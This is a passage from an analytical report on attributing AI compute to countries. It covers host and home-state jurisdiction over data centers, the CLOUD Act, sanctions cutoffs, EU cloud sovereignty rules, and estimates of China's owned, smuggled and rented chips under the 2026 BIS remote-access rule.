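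If the suspended Affiliates Rule had been in force, BIS could have listed Swiftdata alone, and the restrictions would have extended to Megaspeed and every other subsidiary at least half owned by Swiftdata's group. Under the old standard, BIS had to name each of them, and a new subsidiary would need its own listing. Apex would have needed its own listing under either rule, because its connection to the group is a financial arrangement and its owner, Alibaba, isn't on the list of seven.

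An analyst counting Megaspeed's chips by ultimate parent should provisionally record them under Singapore, mark the parent as unknown, and calculate China's total both with and without them. Counting them as Chinese because of the investigation would confuse who owns the chips with who is suspected of using them.

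## What legal power follows from location and from nationality

The nationality of a company like DayOne or Megaspeed matters mainly because of the orders a government could give it. Jurisdiction is the legal authority to make and apply rules. States claim it on several grounds, two of which matter most for data centers. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Richardson and colleagues take both principles from the *Restatement (Fourth)* of US foreign relations law, a reference work by American legal scholars. They call a home-country operator a "jurisdictional hook" because it gives the home government a legal basis for orders about a data center abroad.

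Both principles apply to the hypothetical Dublin site, giving Ireland, the United States and Germany legal claims that do not cancel one another. Irish law applies because the chips are in Ireland. International law also generally treats a company as a national of the country where it is registered, so the subsidiary that runs the site is Irish too. The United States can order the American parent company to instruct the subsidiary, and Germany could give orders to the German tenant.

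### Claims and control

A state with a good legal claim may still be unable to enforce it. Richardson and colleagues write that the outcome depends on the state's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any international agreements. Location matters most for enforcement, because a state may make rules for its companies abroad but may not send police into another country without consent. Irish police can enter the Dublin site, but American police would need Ireland's consent. An American order works there only because the parent has staff, money and customers in the United States that it could lose.

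The two governments therefore have different powers over the same machines:

| Power | Ireland (host state) | United States (parent's home state) |
|---|---|---|
| Get data | Can serve a warrant on the subsidiary or take the disks, which may be encrypted | Can order the parent to hand over data it controls |
| Restrict use | Can regulate the subsidiary and its services | Can forbid the parent to serve a customer, or attach conditions to chip exports |
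| Stop the service | Can cut the power or close the site | Can order the parent to suspend accounts |
| Take the machines | Can seize them | Can't, unless Ireland helps |

About 72% of the world's AI compute is within the US government's territorial powers. American companies run roughly another 10% abroad, by the estimate above, and for that share the government depends on the companies to obey its orders because it can't physically reach the machines.

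### What the host state can do

A host state's easiest decision is to refuse new capacity. For several years from 2021, Ireland's grid operator offered almost no connections to new data centers around Dublin. Refusing new capacity limits how much compute arrives but does not affect chips already running.

Inspectors can enter a running site, count the servers, read serial numbers and measure electricity use, which is enough to check an operator's statements about capacity. They would need the operator's records or a customer's help to find out what that customer is computing.

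Seizure is the most drastic option, but a government that controls a company's head office may not control its factories abroad. Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands, has a Chinese owner and does much of its production in China. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked an old emergency law that let him block the company's decisions, and soon afterwards an Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which European carmakers relied on, and the minister suspended his order in November.

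A government that seized the Dublin chips could wipe the servers and install its own software, since an H100 works without its owner's permission. But it would lose the cloud company's engineers, and the United States could block replacement or newer chips. Under some investment treaties, the government that seized the chips might also have to compensate the owner.

### Orders for data

In the best-known dispute over data orders, an American court issued a warrant in 2013 for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in a data center in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not extend to Ireland. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

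The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. A court asks whether it has authority over the provider and whether the provider can get the data, and an American parent can normally get data from a subsidiary it owns. A University of Cologne legal opinion for the German interior ministry also concluded that the act applies to data in EU data centers, according to the German article *Cloud*.

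The act isn't limited to American companies, because a European provider with enough business in the United States can also be under a US court's authority. It does have other limits:

- Prosecutors need a warrant, with a judge's approval, to get the content of a customer's files.
- The act doesn't oblige a provider to decrypt data when only the customer has the key.
- It gives no power to stop a training run or take chips.

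The most valuable AI data within its scope are probably a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, if the customer stores them with the provider. Encryption protects weights better in storage than in use, because a chip has to work on the decrypted numbers.

A provider can ask the court to cancel an order if obeying it would break foreign law, but the act's procedure for this covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, the first of which were Britain and Australia. Elsewhere, the provider has to rely on general arguments about respect for other countries' laws. EU data protection law restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities without an international agreement, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. A provider in Dublin could therefore be fined under EU law for obeying a US order and penalized in the United States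 for refusing it.

On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. The senators asked about data from UGAP, which buys for French schools, town halls and other public bodies. Carniaux could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass the data to the US government without French consent, according to Heise's *Not sovereign* and PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* gives the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Microsoft said in its defense that no such order had affected a European company, and that its contracts had kept customers' data in the EU since January 2025.

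Both points may be true, but they don't answer the senators' question, because a promise about where data are stored is no defense against an order that applies regardless of location. The testimony is good evidence that the company would comply with such an order, but weak evidence of how often the United States would issue one. According to the French Senate's summary, the inquiry later concluded that the French state had failed to protect public data from the big technology companies.

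China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer than the US CLOUD Act. It obliges Chinese organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, which for companies includes work abroad, according to Tech Policy Press. It doesn't require a judge's warrant and has no equivalent of the CLOUD Act's test of control over particular data. Chinese officials and Huawei have denied that it obliges companies to spy. Outsiders can't check this, because the requests would be secret and a company would have little chance of challenging one in court. Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centers, so data there may be exposed to American and Chinese orders.

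### Orders to stop serving a customer

Unlike data orders, sanctions can cut off a customer's service. When the US government puts a person on a sanctions list, American companies generally have to stop serving them, wherever the servers are. These rules usually don't cover foreign subsidiaries, though the Cuba and Iran sanctions do. An American company's Irish subsidiary could in theory keep serving a customer on the list, but in practice it would need its parent's software and engineers, and the parent couldn't help.

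European politicians most often cite the case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never suspended its services to the court itself. In both accounts Khan lost the service because of US sanctions, but neither makes clear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision.

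Microsoft cut off email and other services to another customer, the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, a few days after the EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025. Russia's Rosneft owns 49% of the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff, and Microsoft restored the service within about a week. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The EU was neither Nayara's host state nor Microsoft's home state, but Microsoft had reason to be cautious because it earns a lot of money there.

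Neither case involved AI compute. A provider could suspend a customer's rented chips in the same way, through the control plane. Suspension would probably disrupt a training run more than an email account, because moving the run to another cloud requires thousands of free chips.

Governments can also act against a product instead of a customer. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* notes that a leading American model went offline nine days after the European Commission proposed its cloud law. A government that can force a company to withdraw a model could probably suspend a cloud service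 too.

### Conditions on chip exports

Export licenses give the United States power over data centers that no American company runs. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, on the condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Both companies want more chips, so they have a strong reason to comply.

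The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and later rescinded, combined nationality with location. Only companies with their headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States or a group of allies could get the broadest authorization. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled compute in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

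For an American company with 1 million H100e, the limits were:

- at least 500,000 in the United States
- at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries together
- at most 250,000 elsewhere
- at most 70,000 in any one of those other countries

The company would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance of 250,000 chips. Ireland was on the list of allies but Poland wasn't, so chips in Dublin would have counted toward the 75% and chips in Warsaw toward the 7%. The American government could have withdrawn the authorization from a company that broke the limits, putting its chip supply in many countries at risk. That is a stronger incentive to comply than most fines.

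### European rules on ownership

Some European governments have concluded that a foreign parent is a risk in itself. France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud. Since 2022 the scheme has required providers to have their main offices in the EU, and it limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together.

Similar rules have been harder to apply across the EU. An early draft of the EU's cloud security certificate required providers at the highest level to have their headquarters in a member state and barred non-EU companies from having effective control over them, according to ECIPE (2023), a free-trade think tank in Brussels. The EU still hasn't adopted the certificate. The Commission now wants to limit it to technical security and put ownership rules in a separate law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it proposed on June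 3, 2026.

The proposal has four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria:

| Level | American cloud's EU subsidiary | French-owned cloud with American software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | Allowed with proven safeguards against foreign access and disruption | Allowed if auditors can check the key code |
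| 3 | Barred, unless the Commission approves the United States | Allowed if auditors can check the key code |
| 4 | Barred | Barred if the American supplier controls the software's development |

Level 1 is mostly about location, since the provider, its equipment and the data have to be in the EU. But it also excludes foreign-controlled providers whose home country makes them report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a law, so Chinese clouds would probably fail even Level 1.

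At levels 3 and 4, auditors trace shareholders "up to the ultimate owners" and also look at vetoes, board appointments and commercial or financial influence. SecNumCloud is easier to apply and sometimes stricter. A provider with two unrelated American investors holding 20% each would fail SecNumCloud's 39% limit, but it could reach level 3 if neither investor had decisive influence.

The annexes exclude hardware, so chips aren't part of the test at any level. But Nvidia chips need Nvidia's software, and at level 4 no foreign company may control the development of software in the service. Read literally, this rule could exclude almost every AI cloud in Europe, so the final text will have to be clearer.

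The European Commission can open level 3 to providers from approved countries. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists six conditions for approval, one of which is that the country has no measures forcing a provider to disrupt its service or to apply sanctions that European law doesn't recognize. The United States clearly fails this condition. On a literal reading, any country with its own sanctions law, including Britain and Japan, fails it too. The list of approved countries will therefore be very short unless the Commission interprets the condition loosely.

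The law would apply mainly to public bodies. *Cloud* reports that the Commission expects 70% of government data to need only level 1, 20% level 2 and 9% level 3, which leaves 1% for level 4. American companies could therefore compete for at least 70% of it, and up to 90% if they can meet level 2. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach", according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). The proposal would not stop foreign companies from building data centers in Europe or renting chips to private AI developers.

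Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on November 11, 2026, which committees were due to discuss on December 1. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that the draft is not Parliament's final position. The negotiators think the proposal would allow "label shopping". A provider would choose and pay its own auditor, and the authority in the country of its main establishment would decide on recognition for the whole EU. Other countries could object and the Commission could overrule the decision, but the Irish authority would decide first for an American cloud company with its European head office in Dublin.

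### Cost, capability and trade

Most of the opposition comes from outside the EU, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). One objection is cost, which a new ECIPE study estimates at €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion, as ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study.

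Up to €80 billion of the study's total is for private companies. The proposal doesn't bind them at first, although the Commission could extend it to sectors such as banking and energy, and some companies would probably copy the public rules. Without the private costs, the study's figure is about €35 billion, which is still roughly twice the Commission's upper estimate, rather than six times. Most of the study's total is for rewriting software, a cost that is easy to underestimate.

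The capability objection is stronger for AI than for ordinary cloud services. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, according to the Commission. That share may be enough to serve the tenth of government data at levels 3 and 4. But European companies own few of the world's AI chips, so a ministry that wanted a large AI system at level 3 might find no supplier. The proposal lets public bodies make an exception if there is no reasonable alternative or the cost is disproportionate. If they often use this exception for AI, the ownership rule will have little effect where dependence on foreign companies is greatest.

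The American business lobby AmCham EU opposed the earlier certificate, arguing that excluding companies with foreign headquarters risked retaliation and conflicted with World Trade Organization rules on public purchasing. Those rules forbid governments to treat a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. The Commission relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order, which probably explains why the phrase "public order" appears throughout the proposal. The Commission's case is weakest on whether the measures are necessary, because level 2 accepts safeguards in place of European ownership and a trade panel might ask why safeguards aren't enough at level 3.

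The law firm CMS makes a different objection in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, calling ownership and jurisdiction "blunt" tools for measuring risk. A Canadian case supports this. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for OVHcloud, a French cloud company that would pass any European ownership test, to hand over data on servers in France, Britain and Australia to Canadian police. The proposal partly deals with this by requiring European providers to separate themselves legally and technically from their foreign subsidiaries.

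The reply to all these objections is that safeguards and contracts work until a government orders a company to break them. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that Virkkunen wants to make sure nobody can use a "kill switch". In Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*, Reinier van Lanschot, one of Parliament's negotiators, asks whether a ministry, hospital or grid operator will be next after a court, apparently the one in The Hague. This is an argument for insurance against a rare event that is hard to recover from. It justifies ownership rules for defense or the power grid much better than for a town's library catalog.

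### Sovereign versions of American clouds

American companies have responded with "sovereign" clouds for Europe. Whether these change anything depends on who owns the operator.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud keeps customers' data in the region and separate from the rest of its network, but Amazon still owns it. The separation would make a secret order harder to carry out and give local managers a chance to object. However, the parent would still be under American jurisdiction, and US courts often treat a company as controlling whatever its wholly owned subsidiary holds. The Commission thinks such versions leave the main problems unsolved, which are foreign laws that apply abroad and the risk of disruption.

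Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. It has also said it will store a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use in an emergency. These commitments show that Microsoft considers such an order possible. They improve a customer's chances of keeping its service, but Microsoft would have to comply if it lost in court.

Under the other model, a European company runs the service with American software. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud in France, and Thales controls S3NS, which offers Google's. S3NS received SecNumCloud certification in December 2025. The operator holds the data and decides who can log in, so an American order to Microsoft or Google would yield little data if the two companies have no access. Where data is concerned, a count by ultimate parent would therefore be right to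 move the compute from the United States to France.

It does less to protect continuity of service. The United States could forbid the software company to send updates and could block new chips. The French operator could keep the existing system running for a while, with growing security risks as it missed patches. This would take effect much more slowly than suspending an account, and a customer with a few months' warning could move to another provider.

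## Counting compute by who uses it: the case of China

Counting compute by tenant makes a large difference for China. US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but until November 2026 they did little to stop those companies from renting the same chips in other countries.

At the end of 2025, the chips that companies in mainland China had acquired through official channels made up about 6% of the world's AI compute. Adding smuggled chips and those from China's smaller chip designers raises the share to about 10%, and adding the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad raises it to about 15%.

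### From 6% to 15%

The table adds up China's compute one source at a time. The figure for smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the others come from an April 2026 estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk. Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Source of compute | H100e added | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.46 million | 0.46 million | 2.3% |
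| Huawei chips | 0.70 million | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 0.20 million | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 2.03 million | 10.0% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 3.05 million | 15.1% |

In Zakaria's estimate, legal foreign purchases and Huawei chips total 1.16 million H100e, the same as Epoch AI's count by owner, because he took both figures from Epoch AI's data. He also counts chips from nine smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, which Epoch AI leaves out. That difference comes from missing data, not from a disagreement over whether those chips count as Chinese.

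The other differences come from definitions. Epoch AI's count by owner includes smuggled and rented chips in the world total of about 20 million H100e but doesn't assign them to China. Counting them as Chinese therefore lowers other countries' totals.

Smuggled chips are physically in China, so a count by location should include them. Epoch AI's customs count also puts China at 10%, the same as the table, but this is partly coincidence because the customs count runs to mid-2026 and the table stops at the end of 2025.

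China's total also depends on the unit used. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. These count as only 224,000 H100e because the H20 is relatively slow at arithmetic. But it has a lot of memory bandwidth, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. These chips would therefore add more to China's total if the unit measured inference capacity.

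The last two rows are the least certain. China's share by user would be about 11% if the estimates for smuggled and rented chips were both at the bottom of their published ranges, and about 24% if both were at the top.

### How much compute was smuggled

Epoch AI combines two estimates of the same quantity to get a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

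One Epoch AI estimate starts from smuggling cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The median result is about 530,000 H100e. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Using 10% instead of 25% would multiply the result by 2.5. The estimate also depends heavily on two unproven cases, involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which make up about 90% of the alleged total.

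The other estimate is based on the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one probably handles, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The median is about 700,000 H100e, with a wider range because both inputs are guesses. Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on alleged cases.

Zakaria's own figure for smuggled chips is lower, at 452,000 H100e. About half of the gap is because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more chips, 466,000 against 378,000. The rest is because Epoch AI assumes that more of them were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which does about 2.5 times as many operations per chip as the H100. The ranges are so wide that the two estimates don't really conflict.

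Estimates of the smuggled share of China's compute can look contradictory when they use different totals. Epoch AI's median estimate is "roughly a third" of China's compute, excluding compute rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts smuggled chips at about a fifth of China's supply, including rented compute, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Epoch AI's 660,000 would also be about a fifth of the 3.05 million in the table.

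These figures all count chips that arrived, and fewer may still be working. Zakaria doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and he notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips.

### ChinaTalk's supply and demand counts

ChinaTalk's supply-side count, using its own smuggling figure, is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The rented part is the hardest to estimate. Zakaria listed the known clusters that serve Chinese companies abroad, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. A simulation produced a median of 1.03 million H100e and a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. He also asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

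His colleague Nick Corvino approached the question from the other end. ChinaTalk's demand-side count estimates how much work China's AI systems do and then how many chips that work requires:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 237,000 is the number of H100e that would have to run nonstop to serve all of China's inference, including chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds and surveillance. Corvino assumes that installed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them. The 128,000 is for training. He took the chip-hours that the Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half because he suspects underreporting, and extended the result to other labs. He also assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, since some are in transit, in reserve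 or idle between training runs.

That last step decides the answer. At 10% the total is 5.6 million, and at 30% it is 1.9 million.

The published figure also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips idle between runs. If 20% is the share of chips in use at a given moment, only the chips in use should be divided by it. There are 237,000 of these for inference and an average of about 34,000 for training, and dividing their sum by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

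Zakaria and Corvino compared results only after finishing, but their agreement adds little support for the 2.8 million figure because of the problem with the 20%. ChinaTalk, however, takes the agreement as a sign that the figure is about right. The supply-side count is the better estimate because most of its parts come from sales records or reports about particular sites.

### Why estimates for 2026 disagree

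In April, rented compute made up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for China. A podcast introduction in mid-November still gave the share as "two-fifths", but a week later a new ChinaTalk model lowered the estimate to about a fifth.

The estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent rose from 1.03 million H100e of all kinds in April to about 1.2 million in the new model, which is the figure for clusters large enough to train leading models. If 1.2 million is close to all the compute they rent, and rented compute is a fifth of China's total, then China had about 6 million H100e, roughly double the April figure. Some of that increase is growth during 2026 and some comes from the change of model, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to separate the two.

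The April figure for rented compute was probably too high for its date. According to ChinaTalk, sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. Subtracting that from 1.2 million leaves about 0.5 million at the end of 2025. Zakaria may have included clusters that weren't yet running. Using 0.5 million instead of 1.03 million would lower China's share by user at the end of 2025 from 15% to about 12.5%.

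King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower bound adds up what journalists and companies have reported. King calculated the upper bound by taking the 20 million H100e sold since 2022 and subtracting chips in China, chips held by companies that don't sell cloud services, and chips serving American AI labs. The remaining 9 million is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably rent, and it includes compute that other customers are already using. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate.

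The Institute for Progress estimates that China has 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. The estimate includes domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented compute. Rented compute is about 1 million H100e in 2026, almost the same as in ChinaTalk's April count. So nearly all of the difference between the institute's 4.6 million and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is in chips inside China, most likely because the institute's figure covers a later date. The institute also forecasts that rented compute will reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. That forecast seems to predate the new US rule, since the institute was still urging Washington to restrict access to foreign clouds.

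A larger number for 2026 doesn't mean a larger share of global compute. If global compute has kept growing at 2.6 times a year, it reached about 32 million H100e in mid-2026 and will reach about 52 million by the end of the year. The institute's 4.6 million would be 14% of the mid-year total but 9% of the year-end total.

China's government also publishes compute figures, but in units that are hard to compare with those in other estimates. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that a figure the industry ministry released in April was more than 6,000 times China's total on the Top500 list of supercomputers, though the two aren't directly comparable. A reader's comment on Zakaria's article cites an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) at the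 end of 2025. That would be about 0.8 million H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit ones. The 1.6 million figure falls between the table's totals for chips in China with and without smuggling, which makes it plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### The tenants in Johor and Batam

Most of the rented compute that researchers can trace is in Johor. ChinaTalk found that three Johor data centers hold about 94% of the compute at the overseas sites in Epoch AI's data with links to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital backs, runs the other. Most of the remaining 6% is at a site in Batam that belongs to Oracle. Epoch AI tracks only the largest data centers, so smaller rentals elsewhere would not appear, and Johor's true share is probably lower.

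The best evidence about tenants is DayOne's description of its customers. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which it describes as "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Malaysia accounts for 87% of DayOne's revenue, so if the two percentages cover the same period, at least 56% of DayOne's revenue must come from that customer's business in Malaysia.

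This is strong evidence that one Chinese company dominates DayOne's sites, but it doesn't show how many chips are there or who owns them. DayOne doesn't supply the servers, which may belong to ByteDance or to a cloud company that rents them to ByteDance. Oracle is one candidate, because it has a cluster with ByteDance in Johor, the size of which was the largest uncertainty in Zakaria's model. If Oracle owns the servers, the compute could count as Malaysian by location, American by owner, Chinese by user, and Singaporean by operator if landlords count as operators.

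Chinese companies rent elsewhere too. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 38,000 H100e, through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. ByteDance also has data centers under construction in Brazil, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official.

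Chinese companies also tried to own chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for US licenses to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's description of a November 19 congressional disclosure. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad, and a count by ultimate parent would have included all the new chips.

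### The November 2026 rule

The 2023 headquarters rule covers advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, but it was unclear whether this included renting out the chips. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore apparently rent advanced chips that they couldn't buy.

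BIS published a new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of remote compute (about 760 H100s) to the companies that the 2023 rule covers.

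The threshold applies to the total across "linked" data centers, which share computing work over a network, so a tenant can't avoid it by splitting a cluster among them. It also covers indirect use, so if a Singapore company rents chips and trains a model on them for a Chinese company, that compute counts as Chinese, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Suppliers have to ask the data center how it checks its customers, including whether people or companies in China own or control any of them. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers, according to Holland & Knight. National Law Review (2026) describes the lack of an answer less severely, as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before shipping. Either way, a data center that keeps its customers secret will struggle to get new chips.

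The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs permission, even if the original export was legal. Operators that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, and BIS will judge each application individually.

BIS also says that the 2023 rule always covered chips in a foreign data center if a Chinese company used more than half of the center's compute. The table shows how this reading and the new rule would apply to a tenant with a Chinese parent at sites outside the United States, each with 10,000 H100s.

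| What the tenant rents | New rule | 2023 rule as BIS now reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 700 chips at one site | No license | No license |
| 700 chips at each of two linked sites | License | No license |
| 2,000 chips to train language models | License | No license |
| 2,000 chips only to recommend videos | Exempt, after a report to BIS | No license |
| 6,000 chips to train language models | License | License |

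The claim about 2023 could expose operators to penalties for contracts they thought were legal, and BIS advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks the claim. WilmerHale also points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law didn't already do so. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that support against BIS.

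The exemption for recommender systems covers compute that a customer uses exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. This matters a lot in Johor, because a short-video company needs a lot of compute to choose the next video. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Exclusive use is also hard to verify. The same chips can recommend videos and train a language model at different times, and an inspector counting servers couldn't tell the difference, so BIS would need the tenant's or operator's records. Holland & Knight describe the exemption as part of the new control, so it's unclear whether it would protect a video company that uses more than half of a site from BIS's reading of the 2023 rule.

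Because the rule leaves out data centers in the United States, McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Johor to Northern Virginia unless the Commerce Department closes the gap, which he says it already has the authority to do. Such a move would raise the US share and lower Malaysia's in a count by location, but leave China's share in a count by user unchanged. The rented chips would also be on American territory, where the US government could order the operator to cut off the Chinese companies without relying on export rules for chips abroad.

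### Whether rented compute should count as China's

The main reason to count by user is that Chinese labs train models on rented chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese labs used Blackwell chips. Those labs could only have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up about a third of the compute that China can use to train the most advanced models, compared with a fifth of all Chinese compute.

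The distance between China and the data centers does little to hinder large-scale training, contrary to what Zakaria argued in April. The chips in a training run have to communicate quickly with one another, but they are all in the same place, and it hardly matters if an engineer in Beijing waits a fraction of a second for a response. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. China's limits on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader pointed out to Zakaria.

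The argument against counting compute by user is that a tenant can lose the chips quickly. In early November, Oracle canceled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that the region already has spare capacity after the new rule. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the Chinese lab Zhipu has fallen behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model, and that one source told Reuters the restrictions could delay it into 2027. Contracts of five to seven years offered little protection, because the US government doesn't have to respect a lease between a Malaysian landlord and a Chinese tenant.

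Chips inside China are much harder for the United States to cut off. It can refuse to sell more of them or to service them, but it can't switch off an H20 in a Shanghai data center.

OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all of their compute, and analysts routinely describe it as theirs. But these companies, their cloud providers and their chip suppliers are mostly under the US government, which isn't trying to reduce their supply. A Chinese tenant in Johor depends on American chips and often on an American operator. Counting its compute as Chinese is reasonable for estimating what China's labs can train this year, but misleading for estimating how much compute they would keep in a serious dispute with the United States.

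Another practical problem with counting by user is that nobody does it for the whole world. Epoch AI's data on users cover five American developers, and even for these the line between using compute and benefiting from it isn't clear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some OpenAI and Anthropic models for their cloud customers, on chips that the developers may not be able to move to research. Including these chips changes a developer's total by around 10 to 25%. Without a worldwide count, China's 15% share by user has no counterpart for Britain, India or the United States, and a table that put it beside other countries' shares by location would count the Johor chips twice.

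The cleanest solution is to report rented compute on a separate line, as ChinaTalk does, and to estimate how much of it China would keep. ChinaTalk's model of the new rule does roughly this. In the model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays the growth of China's compute for advanced training by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the rule stopped half of the rented compute, China would lose about a tenth of its total compute but a sixth of what it can use for the most advanced training. How much the rule stops will depend mostly on how many licenses BIS grants and how BIS interprets the exemption for recommender systems.

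## How classification choices change the national figures

The effect of an attribution rule is easiest to see in a hypothetical world where every count uses the same data. The world used here has 100 units of compute at six sites.

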